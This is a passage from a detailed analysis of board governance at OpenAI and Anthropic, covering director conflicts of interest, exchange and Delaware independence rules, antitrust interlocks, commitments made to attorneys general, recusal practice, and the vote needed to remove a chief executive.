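| Hoffman: Inflection AI and Greylock | Prices and access for start-ups; plans for competing products | No, unless he also sold his investments |
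| D'Angelo: Quora, owner of Poe | ChatGPT features; prices and release dates of models that Poe resells | Only if he also gave up his Quora shares |
| Vélez: Nubank | Prices, early access, products for banks | Only if he also gave up his Nubank shares |
| Vince: BNY | The same, and audit of revenue that includes BNY's | Largely, apart from any BNY shares he kept |
| Narasimhan: Novartis | Anthropic's move into drug research; dealings with rival drug makers; limits on biology | Largely, apart from any Novartis shares he kept |
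| Narasimhan: Anthropic shares | Safety measures that reduce profit | No |
| Razavi: Spark Capital | Fundraising; profit against safety; timing of share sales | Only if she also gave up her share of the fund's gains |
| Ogunlesi: Global Infrastructure Partners and BlackRock | Contracts for data centres and power | Only if he also gave up his investments in them |
| Microsoft: observer seat | Confidential plans; computing contracts | No outside job to leave; Microsoft had to give up the seat |
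| Christiano: CAISI | What OpenAI gives the government to test, and its response to the results | Yes, except for confidential knowledge he already has |
| Kolter: Carnegie Mellon | Foundation grants; readiness to oppose management | Yes |
| Kolter: Gray Swan AI | Choice of outside testers; weight given to their findings | Only if he also gave up any shares |
| Karnofsky: Open Philanthropy | Use of the grant | Yes |
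| Karnofsky: marriage to Daniela Amodei | Decisions about the Amodeis; later, anything useful to Anthropic | No |
| Zilis: Neuralink and Musk | Relations with Musk; information useful to his AI company | The job, yes; the personal tie, no |

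## Testing the ties against the rules on director independence

These ties can affect whether a director counts as independent, though few would keep anyone off a board. Independence affects which committees a director may join and how much weight a court gives the director's vote on a deal. A lawyer advising the board would start with the stock exchange's rules, because they set specific figures. Delaware corporate law, antitrust law and charity law come next, followed by any promises the company has made to regulators. A director can pass one of these tests and fail another, because each addresses a different risk.

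### What the stock exchanges require

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq. Neither exchange's rules apply to OpenAI yet because it is still private. Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027.

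Both exchanges combine a general judgement by the board with a set of fixed disqualifications. Under Section 303A of the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual*, the board must determine that a director has no material relationship with the company, either directly or through another organisation. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 is similar: the board must conclude that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. A director whom the board is happy with still fails if a fixed test catches him or her. These three matter most at an AI company:

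| Fixed test | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment by the listed company | Now or within the last three years | The same |
| Personal pay from the listed company | Over $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving out board fees | The same |
| Payments between the listed company and the director's other organisation | Director is a current employee there, and payments in either direction in any of the last three fiscal years exceed $1 million or 2% of that organisation's revenue, whichever is greater | Director is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer there, and payments in either direction in the current or any of the last three fiscal years exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |

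The exclusion of board fees matters for the design of a full-time seat. A non-employee director's fees for board and committee work do not count towards the $120,000, however large they are, and neither exchange sets a ceiling on them. The same sum paid under a consulting agreement would count, and a director whom the company hired as an employee would fail for as long as the job lasted and for three years afterwards. Full-time pay therefore does not necessarily prevent a director from being legally independent. It may still give the director a strong reason to keep the seat, but the fixed tests do not cover that.

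The look-back periods are also narrower than they appear. The payments test covers three years of payments, but only those to or from the director's current employer. Under the NYSE's commentary, boards need not apply this test to a former employer. A bank chief executive who resigned to take a full-time board seat would therefore pass it the next day, even if the bank had been a very large customer for years. The board would still have to weigh any bank shares she held or deferred bonus she was owed as part of its general judgement of her independence.

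The NYSE also doesn't disqualify a director just for owning shares in the listed company, even a significant stake, because its concern is independence from management. Nasdaq takes the same position. Share ownership alone therefore wouldn't make either Yasmin Razavi, who is tied to Anthropic through Spark Capital, or Vas Narasimhan, who has a personal stake, fail a fixed test.

Ties to competitors mostly pass the fixed tests too, because a competitor usually pays the company nothing. If OpenAI had been listed, Reid Hoffman's interest in Inflection AI could have passed every one of them, and so could a government job like Paul Christiano's. A board could still find such a tie material under its general judgement, but it would be judging a colleague without a numerical threshold to constrain its decision.

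The stock exchanges' definition of family includes in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, other than domestic staff. If OpenAI had been a listed company in 2017 and Dario Amodei one of its executive officers, Holden Karnofsky would have failed the independence test simply because they lived together. The definition leaves out close relationships between people who are not married and do not share a home, so it might not have covered the tie between Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk.

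Audit committee members at listed companies face an extra test under Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They may not accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small, beyond their pay as directors. The ban also covers fees paid to a firm where the member is an executive officer, if they are for legal, accounting, consulting, investment banking or financial advisory work. The rule could affect Robin Vince of BNY, whom OpenAI chose to chair its audit committee. BNY can buy OpenAI's models without triggering the rule, but if a listed OpenAI hired BNY as a financial adviser, he would have to leave the committee.

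### A bank that passes and a start-up that fails

Suppose an AI lab with $30 billion in annual revenue is considering two candidates for its board. One is the chief executive of a bank that has $20 billion in revenue and pays the lab $50 million a year. The other runs a start-up that has $40 million in revenue and receives $5 million a year from the lab, say for testing its models. Neither has any other tie to the lab.

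| | Bank chief executive | Head of the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $50 million, from the bank to the lab | $5 million, from the lab to the start-up |
| NYSE limit | $400 million (2% of the bank's $20 billion) | $1 million (2% of $40 million is only $800,000, so the higher fixed sum applies) |
| NYSE result | Passes | Fails |
| Nasdaq limit | $1.5 billion (5% of the lab's $30 billion) | $2 million (5% of the start-up's $40 million) |
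| Nasdaq result | Passes | Fails |

The bank's contract is ten times as large as the start-up's, yet the bank's chief executive passes easily on both exchanges. The NYSE compares the payment with the revenue of the director's other firm. The bank's $50 million is 0.25% of its revenue. The start-up gets an eighth of its revenue from the lab, so the lab's managers could seriously damage it by ending the contract, and its founder would know this whenever she considered voting against them. This result is sensible for rules meant to protect directors from pressure by management.

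It is less sensible as a test of whether the bank chief executive has a conflict. A 20% discount would save his bank $10 million a year. If the bank had rebuilt its customer service around the lab's models, he might care a great deal about prices and release dates, and the fixed tests wouldn't cover that interest. The board would have to rely on its general judgement, or ask him to recuse himself when prices come up.

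The two exchanges can reach different results when a small firm is the lab's customer. If the start-up pays the lab $5 million for access to its models, instead of receiving $5 million from the lab, its founder still fails the NYSE test, because the $1 million limit applies whichever way the money flows. On Nasdaq she now passes, even though her product might stop working if the lab cut off her access. Nasdaq compares the payment with the recipient's revenue, and $5 million is a tiny share of the lab's $30 billion.

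This difference could affect OpenAI's choice of exchange. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, pays OpenAI for models. Those payments would almost certainly not disqualify him under Nasdaq's fixed test, but they would under the NYSE's if they exceeded $1 million or 2% of Quora's revenue, whichever is greater. Quora is private and doesn't publish the figures. The same question would arise about Bret Taylor if his start-up, Sierra, buys models from OpenAI.

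The Nasdaq limit is so high that it hardly matters for Anthropic's customers. Five percent of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1.66 billion. Its five largest customers each account for about 5% of revenue on average, so only a customer of around that size could have its chief executive disqualified as an independent director. If Novartis turned out to be paying Anthropic $100 million a year, Narasimhan would still pass this test easily.

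### Delaware law and the single decision

The exchange tests classify a director in general. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, the question is whether a director has an interest in a particular decision. A director who is independent under the exchange rules may therefore have a serious interest in a vote on a data centre, while a chief executive, who can never be independent under those rules, may have no personal interest in it.

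Delaware amended Section 144 of its corporation law in March 2025. The section now defines a disinterested director as one who is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Relationships include employment, family and financial ties.

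The amended law gives a company three ways to protect a deal in which a director has an interest:

- The directors learn the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested ones approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it.
- Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
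- The company shows that the deal was fair to it and its shareholders.

A deal with a controlling shareholder has to meet further conditions.

The 2025 amendments also made the exchange tests matter more in court. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, the court must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not personally a party. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder needs substantial and particular facts about a material interest or relationship.

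When the lab's board votes on renewing the bank's contract, the bank's chief executive starts with the presumption in his favour, because the bank is the party to the contract and he isn't. A shareholder could probably defeat the presumption by pointing out that he runs the bank. That would be much harder in a vote on the general price list for large customers, where his bank is one buyer among hundreds. Outside ties are most likely to go unchallenged in these broader votes. The presumption is available to Anthropic's directors now, and would become available to those of OpenAI Group when it lists.

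Under Section 365, Delaware's separate provision for public benefit corporations, owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict when weighing profit against the public benefit, unless the shares would also create a conflict at an ordinary company. Narasimhan's Anthropic shares may therefore give him a personal reason to prefer profit without giving him a legal conflict in a vote on safety. Legislators had a practical reason for this rule, since companies commonly pay directors in shares and the opposite rule would give most of them a conflict on the board's central question.

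### Interlocks, charity boards and government jobs

The exchanges largely ignore ties to competitors, but Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law of 1914, covers them. It forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations, whether or not the arrangement has done harm. Recusal from particular matters doesn't cure a breach, because the law forbids holding both positions.

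For 2026, the ban applies if each corporation has more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, which is roughly its net worth. An interlock is exempt if either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200 or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total.

The statute covers corporations above the size threshold, listed or not, though press reports sometimes wrongly describe it as a rule for listed companies. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission even applied it to a private equity firm that was not a corporation, Quantum Energy Partners, when it barred the firm from taking a board seat at the gas producer EQT. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was also unlisted, included a claim about interlocks through Hoffman and a Microsoft executive who had been an observer. In January 2025 the Commission and the Justice Department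 told the court that resignations do not automatically end such a claim.

D'Angelo is an officer of Quora and a director of OpenAI Group, and both companies sell access to chatbots. Whether this breaks the law depends on whether Quora's Poe and OpenAI's ChatGPT are competitors in the antitrust sense, on Quora's net worth and on how much Poe earns. OpenAI's size does not help him, because an exemption would have to be based on the two firms' competing sales, and ChatGPT is a large part of OpenAI's business. Taylor's position at Sierra raises the same question, because Sierra and OpenAI both sell software agents to businesses. These facts do not establish a breach, and most of the information that would settle the matter is private.

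The law also lets a director who was eligible when elected stay for a year after the companies begin to compete. If Anthropic started to sell its own drugs in competition with Novartis, and those sales exceeded the exempt amounts, Narasimhan would have a year to give up one of his positions. The ban doesn't cover ordinary investments, so a venture capitalist can sit on an AI company's board and own a stake in its rival, as Marc Andreessen did at Meta. If the venture capitalist's firm also puts someone on the rival's board, the antitrust agencies may treat the firm as the "person" who serves on both.

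At charities, the problem is instead that paid staff and their relatives may take over the board that is supposed to supervise them. Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code limits such people to 49% of the directors of a public benefit charity. The limit covers anyone the charity is paying for services provided in the past twelve months, along with their close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count, so a reasonable fee would not bring a full-time director under the limit. Neither exchange requires directors' fees to be reasonable.

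This limit doesn't directly govern the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation, because Section 5227 applies to charities incorporated in California. The Foundation would be unlikely to break it anyway, since Altman is the only one of its eleven directors known to be an OpenAI employee. The rule also doesn't address the Foundation's actual difficulty, which involves customers, competitors, and directors who also serve on the board of the business.

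Directors who also hold a federal job are subject to Section 208 of the federal criminal code, which generally forbids government employees to work on a matter that would affect the finances of an organisation they serve as director. The statute restricts only what Christiano does for the government, which probably explains why his published recusal covers his work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and not his work for OpenAI. Section 208 can also apply to matters that affect a small, identifiable group of companies, so it may restrict his work on standards for leading AI developers even where his published terms are unclear.

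### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI is not a listed company, but it has already accepted some rules on director independence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose its restructuring in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the Group board to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". The Group must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors.

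The California wording, "could compromise", is stricter than Nasdaq's general test, which disqualifies a director only if a relationship *would* interfere with judgement. It also sets no minimum value for the contracts that count. Taken literally, it would exclude the chief executive of almost any significant customer. But under the agreement the Group board decides who meets the standard, so the directors judge one another's independence.

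The Group has nine voting directors, so at least five must be independent. Altman is an employee. Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince have the commercial ties already described. That leaves Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. The Group can therefore keep its promise only if its board has found at least two of the five directors with commercial ties to be independent. Vince is presumably one of them, since he could not otherwise chair the audit committee. These findings may be defensible, especially where the contracts are small, but OpenAI should be able to explain them.

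The California agreement requires a finding about director independence at the Group, but OpenAI's website has listed independent directors only for the nonprofit. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* (2025) reproduced that list from OpenAI's page on its structure. Mostly the same people sit on both boards, but their ties could matter more at the Group because it signs the contracts.

The agreement may matter even more after a listing. Both exchanges exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors, from needing an independent majority and from the usual rules on pay and nominating committees. Because the Foundation appoints all the Group's directors, a listed OpenAI could probably claim the exemption. Its promise to California would then be the main rule keeping a majority of the Group board independent. The exchange's rules would still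 require an independent audit committee.

The two states also required some separation between the boards. California's agreement requires that, within a year, at least one current director of the nonprofit, in addition to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, serve only on the Foundation board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the Group board.

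Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the late-October deadline, and TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) confirms that he has no vote at the Group. His appointment plainly meets Delaware's version. California's is less clear because of the word "current". If it means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed, one of the people on both boards should have given up the Group seat, and none did. If it means someone who is a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The second reading seems reasonable, and *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website otherwise very critical of the company, accepts that he met the requirement. It grades OpenAI as meeting the minimum but not the intent, because nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards.

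With two such directors instead of one, the Foundation could form a committee of disinterested directors under Section 144, which requires at least two members. This could help when the Foundation and the Group negotiate with each other, for example over the staff and computing that the Group must provide. Nine directors owe loyalty to both sides, because Delaware's courts have long held that a person on two boards owes each an undivided duty. If those nine count as interested, the Foundation's only disinterested directors are Kolter and Christiano. It could not have formed a committee before September, and it could not form one now if either man were ill or had a conflict of his own.

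California also requires directors who serve on both boards to be trained each year in the duties they owe to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. This arrangement is a little odd because an officer of the Group is teaching directors when to put the Foundation first, although the outside lawyers may help.

The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to name the independent directors, explain the standard the board applies, and list the members of the three committees. The agreement does not require these disclosures. As of December, OpenAI was not known to have explained its findings in the mission report or elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore check that the Group has promised an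 independent majority, but not how it concluded that it has one. If the attorney general thinks a finding is wrong, he can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Other people are not parties to the agreement, so they can only try to persuade him to act.

The voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not seem to add a test of director independence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but neither mentioned a rule about who may sit on a board.

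### What Anthropic has disclosed

When a company sells shares to the public, SEC rules require its prospectus to identify which directors the board considers independent. The prospectus must also describe any company dealings above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest.

Reed Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director, according to Reuters, so the board has evidently found him independent. The Reuters and NDTV Profit reports on the filing don't give the board's findings about Razavi, Narasimhan and Liddell, and their committee posts don't show whether they are independent. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the safety committee, but no exchange rule requires independent directors on such a committee. Narasimhan also chairs the pay committee, which would normally imply independence, but a controlled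 company like Anthropic may appoint directors who aren't independent to that committee.

The audit committee will be a better guide, because controlled companies are not exempt from the rules for it. Nasdaq requires the committee to have at least three members within a year of listing, all of them independent and able to pass the stricter SEC test on fees. Anthropic has only four non-employee directors, so unless the Trust fills its empty seat or the board grows, at least three of them must qualify and take on audit work alongside their other committees.

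The clearest related-party deal in the press coverage is Narasimhan's purchase of preferred shares for about $10 million, more than eighty times the disclosure threshold. The purchase does not affect the $120,000 pay test, because the company was not paying him for services.

The disclosure rule also covers anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, which is how contracts with a supplier that is also a major investor usually become public. This may work less well at Anthropic in future because Class N stock normally carries no vote. A strategic partner that holds only Class N might not count as a large shareholder under the rule, however much of the company it owns. Readers interested in Anthropic's dealings with its suppliers can also check its material contracts and the notes to its accounts.

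Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If the Trust lost its seats that way, Anthropic would probably remain a controlled company, because the founders would then hold a majority of the votes for directors. Nasdaq would still not require a majority of independent directors, and the founders would choose the board that supervises them.

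## Managing a conflict while the director keeps the outside job

Boards usually let a director with a conflict keep both positions. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that the director routinely discloses the conflict, the board considers it, and the director leaves the room and does not vote whenever the matter comes up. This procedure suits a conflict that arises once or twice a year, but works much less well for Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards while running Sierra, which is now OpenAI's customer, partner and competitor.

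### From disclosure to resignation

Suppose OpenAI were renegotiating the price BNY pays for OpenAI's models. Robin Vince, who runs the bank and sits on both OpenAI boards, would begin by disclosing his interest. The other directors already know where he works, so he would need to give them details such as how much BNY spends, how far it depends on the models, and whether his bonus would rise if it paid less. If they approved the deal without such details, their approval would not by itself protect it in a Delaware court.

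The other directors would then decide how serious the conflict is and, later, whether to approve the contract. The person who negotiates it must also be free of conflicts. In *HMG/Courtland Properties v. Gray* (1999), a property company had sold buildings to a group that included one of its directors, Fieber. He disclosed his interest and abstained. But Gray, the director who negotiated for the company, secretly had a share in the purchase too, and Fieber knew it. The Delaware court held both men liable. It found that Fieber's abstention did not excuse his silence about Gray.

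OpenAI could also keep its negotiating papers from Vince, but a director normally has a right to see what the rest of the board sees. Another Delaware decision, *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice from a director if he agreed to this beforehand, if the board openly forms a committee without him, or once he and the company are plainly opponents. It is therefore easiest to agree on limits before a director joins.

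To recuse himself properly, Vince would have to leave before the discussion started and avoid talking about the contract with colleagues or OpenAI staff elsewhere. The minutes would record when he left and returned, but outsiders rarely see such records. When Meta told shareholders that Marc Andreessen's stake in Within had not affected his independence, it did not say whether he had recused himself from the decision to buy Within, according to Meyer.

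If the conflict keeps coming back, the director can sell the financial interest or resign from one of the positions. A sale is enough for a passive investor, but not for Vince, who would still run BNY after selling all his shares.

| Step | When it is enough | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The interest is remote or merely apparent | Colleagues learn of a tie from the press, or the register is out of date |
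| Decision by unconflicted directors | There is one deal, and at least two directors are free to refuse it | The conflicted director picked the negotiator or the committee |
| Limits on information | The company can separate the sensitive papers from the rest | The director's other firm seems to anticipate the company's plans |
| Recusal | The conflict is narrow and comes up rarely | Absences multiply, or the director lobbies colleagues outside the meeting |
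| Sale of the interest | The director's only tie is financial | A relative keeps a stake, or the director is still owed money |
| Resignation from one position | The two firms overlap in their main business | It comes only after the director has learned the rival's plans |

### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is the easiest step, and for many conflicts boards take no other. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive it. They had students estimate how much money was in jars of coins. These estimators earned more for closer guesses but saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed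 high, and the estimators in only one of those groups knew about this incentive.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Estimators who were told of the conflict trusted the advisers less and discounted their advice more, but not by enough, so their guesses still rose by $1.30. They earned less than the estimators who weren't told. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning and expected the estimators to discount their advice.

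Later experiments had mixed results on whether disclosure makes advice worse. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that advisers were about as truthful with disclosure as without it, and did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Church and Kuang (2009) let people who received biased advice punish the adviser at a cost to themselves. Disclosure alone again made the advice worse, but disclosure combined with the power to punish made it better.

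Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow his advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

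These were mostly strangers playing for small sums. A trial that John and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2019 is closer to a boardroom, because it involved experts judging work in their own field. A medical journal showed the authors' conflicts of interest to a random selection of its reviewers but not to the others. Across 3,041 reviews of about 1,500 manuscripts, the average quality score was about 2.7 out of 5 in both groups, so the reviewers who saw the disclosures apparently made no use of them.

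Disclosure seems to do more good before someone takes on a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A candidate for a board seat might likewise sell a conflicting shareholding before joining.

None of these experiments tested company directors, who have legal duties and reputations to protect but also years of friendship with the colleagues they would have to doubt. Still, a board has little reason to think its members will correct for a conflict just because they have heard about it. The board can have the company's lawyer explain the conflict, get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the decision, and vote after the conflicted director has left the room.

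### Bret Taylor and Sierra

Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023, as part of the agreement that brought Sam Altman back. He was already setting up Sierra with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. Sierra launched in February 2024 with $110 million from investors, and makes AI agents that answer customers' calls and messages for large companies. When Robison (2024) asked him about the overlap in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, Taylor replied that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI, among other developers, and that he did not see it as a direct competitor. He said that his work at OpenAI was governance rather than daily operations, and that Sierra was selling a product to businesses, not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He said he could recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

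This was a reasonable position in early 2024, when OpenAI sold mainly a chatbot and access to its models. But in February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage AI agents. Fortune (2026) called it OpenAI's most aggressive move yet into the corporate world. OpenAI markets Frontier for call centres, among other uses. Sierra and Decagon, which both make customer-service agents, joined its first group of partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents*. OpenAI can therefore help or hurt Sierra's rivals through its choice of partners and the terms it gives them.

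The overlap became direct on 22 July 2026, when OpenAI launched Presence, its own customer service product (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI launches Presence for enterprise voice agents*). A company using Presence starts with a specific job, and OpenAI's examples include billing problems and insurance claims. OpenAI also describes customer support and voice as strong early uses. Sierra does the same kind of work. The insurer Guardian Life will use Sierra for calls about dental benefits, payments and claim checks (Dina, 2026, *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*).

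Sierra's valuation has also almost doubled since May. In November 2026, the company announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, which makes each 1% of it worth $300 million. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports annual recurring revenue of more than $400 million and customers that include almost half of the Fortune 50. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) lists GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, among the company's returning investors, so one of OpenAI's main competitors has a financial interest in the company that OpenAI's chair runs.

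Read literally, Taylor's promise now covers much of OpenAI's business. It would apply to spending on Presence, terms for Frontier's partners, the prices Sierra pays for models, and any proposal to buy a customer-service start-up. It might also apply to the release date of a new voice model. Taylor could fairly answer that managers settle most of these matters without a board vote, and that computing contracts, consumer products and safety take up more of the board's time. But the distinction he drew in 2024 no longer holds, because OpenAI now sells the same kind of product as Sierra to similar customers.

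As of December 2026, neither Taylor nor OpenAI was known to have identified any decision from which he recused himself. He may have done so often without the public knowing, since a private company doesn't have to publish its minutes. OpenAI's draft papers for a stock market listing aren't public yet, because it filed them confidentially, as Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported in June. A public prospectus would probably have to describe Sierra's dealings with OpenAI, but not list Taylor's recusals.

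### When recusal works, and when it breaks down

Recusal lets a company keep a director who knows something its other directors don't. If a director recuses herself from two decisions out of forty in a year, the board loses her judgement on 5% of its work and keeps it on the rest. The board could easily lose more by replacing her with someone who has no ties, especially if the newcomer knows little about AI. Recusal is also easy to enforce when the conflict is narrow, because everyone can tell when the board is discussing one supplier's contract, as with Altman's recusal over the fusion company Helion.

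Recusal becomes less practical as the two companies compete in more areas. Eric Schmidt joined Apple's board in 2006 while he was chief executive of Google. He recused himself from discussions of the iPhone once Google was developing Android, its phone software. When he resigned in 2009, Steve Jobs explained that Schmidt would have had to miss ever larger parts of Apple's meetings because Google was entering more of Apple's main businesses. The arrangement had already become less valuable to both companies before it ended. Reid Hoffman, by contrast, left OpenAI's board in 2023 before his investments forced him to leave.

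Nell Minow, who advises investors on corporate governance, doubted that recusal could work for directors with interests in rival AI firms, telling Meyer in 2023 that "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy." Her objection is too broad for a bank chief executive, whose interest in AI prices may come up only occasionally, but it fits a director who runs another AI company much better. The launch of Presence created a second overlap on OpenAI's board. OpenAI names the Spanish bank BBVA as a partner in developing the product and says BBVA is exploring voice support for its customers in Mexico. David Vélez's Nubank competes with BBVA there, so he might have to leave some of the same discussions as Taylor.

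A director who leaves the room may still learn or guess what was said there. If Taylor missed every discussion of Presence, he could still learn from the annual budget how many engineers OpenAI had assigned to it and how much revenue it expected. He might also infer from the computing plan when the next voice model would be ready. OpenAI's lawyers could black out those figures, but its chair would then be approving a budget he couldn't fully read. He also has to know roughly what an item is about before he can decide to recuse himself from it. This matters even if everyone acts honestly, because Taylor can't forget what he knows about OpenAI when he plans Sierra's next product, any more than Paul Christiano can forget what he may have learned in government about OpenAI's rivals.

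Colleagues may also give a recused director what they think he wants. When Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, for example, Elon Musk chaired both companies and was SolarCity's largest shareholder. He recused himself from Tesla's vote on the deal, but he had already pressed the board repeatedly to consider it, and he kept discussing it with managers and the board's bankers. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that he had been more involved than someone with his conflict should be, and it criticised the board for not forming an independent committee. The court still upheld the deal because it found the price fair, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2023. It took years of litigation to establish that Tesla had not overpaid despite the flawed process.

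Taylor has far less power at OpenAI than Musk has at Tesla, but a chair usually sets the agenda, runs the meetings and speaks to the chief executive between them, and Taylor would still do all of this if he only sat out votes. At a minimum, OpenAI could have another director take over those tasks for anything involving agents for businesses and publish the number of recusals each year. If Taylor would have to miss part of the ordinary discussion of strategy or the budget at most meetings, recusal is no longer enough, and he should give up either the chair or Sierra. OpenAI's current products suggest that he is close to that point. There is no public evidence that he has misused his position.

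### The vote to remove the chief executive

Recusal can also change the result of a vote, depending on whether the recused director still counts toward the total. OpenAI reportedly adopted bylaws in October 2025 that require two thirds of the Group's non-employee directors to agree before dismissing the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of an analysis by Columbia law professor David Schizer. Musk's lawyers engaged Schizer as an expert witness in the case against OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. That role gives him no reason to misquote a bylaw, but the newsletter's account is second-hand and not entirely consistent.

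Shopifreaks wrote in May 2026 that Altman needed only two other directors on his side to keep his job. The Group then had seven voting directors, and all but Altman were non-employees. If only those six counted towards the two thirds, four votes could remove him, and he would have needed three allies to prevent that. Two allies would have been enough only if Altman also counted, because removal would then have taken five of the seven votes. It is therefore unconfirmed which directors count towards the two thirds.

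On the present board, the difference has no effect unless a director recuses themselves. The Group has nine voting directors, eight of them non-employees. Two thirds of eight is 5.33, which rounds up to six, and two thirds of nine is also six. Either way, six of Altman's eight colleagues must agree to remove him, so three can keep him in office. The next table uses the rule as reported and counts only the eight non-employees in the total.

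| Directors who recuse themselves | Votes needed if they still count | Votes needed if they drop out of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| One | 6 of the other 7 | 5 of the other 7 |
| Two | All 6 of the others | 4 of the other 6 |
| Three | Removal is impossible | 4 of the other 5 |

If recused directors still count toward the total, recusal has the same effect as a vote to keep Altman. If two scrupulous directors recused themselves, any one of the other six could block his removal. An ally of Altman could also use a minor conflict as a respectable reason not to vote. If recused directors don't count, the risk is instead that, after two recusals, only four of the eight non-employee directors could remove him.

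Most outside ties would not require a director to miss this vote. BNY's contract doesn't give Vince a personal interest in who runs OpenAI, but Taylor might have one. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reports that some shareholders have privately suggested him as Altman's successor, though Taylor publicly praised Altman in the same article. A director who might get the job should not vote on whether it becomes vacant. If Taylor recused himself but still counted toward the board's total, six of the other seven directors would have to agree.

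The two-thirds rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him. One was Ilya Sutskever, an employee, whose vote would not count under the rule as reported. The other three were the board's only non-employee directors, so the eligible vote would have been unanimous. The rule makes removal harder now mainly because there are more non-employee directors to persuade.

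Shopifreaks also notes that supermajority rules have become less common, with just over a third of S&P 500 companies using them in 2024, according to the advisory firm ISS. The comparison is weak because such rules usually govern shareholder votes on matters such as charter changes, and seldom set how many directors must vote to dismiss a chief executive. A public listing would require OpenAI to file its bylaws, which should settle which directors count toward the required vote. The board would do well to decide what happens when a director recuses themselves before then, and not during a dispute over the chief executive.

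The Foundation can also replace the Group's directors, and their successors could dismiss Altman. If an ordinary majority of the Foundation's eleven directors is enough for this, six would have to agree. Zico Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote at the Group, could supply two of those votes, so only four of Altman's eight non-employee colleagues on the Group's board would have to join them. But those four would be voting to replace members of their own board.

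### Serving on both OpenAI boards

Nine people vote on both the Foundation and the Group boards, which gives them a conflict of interest that would remain even if they all left their outside jobs. Both organisations usually want the Group to do well, but their interests conflict when one wants something from the other, such as staff, money, shares or permission.

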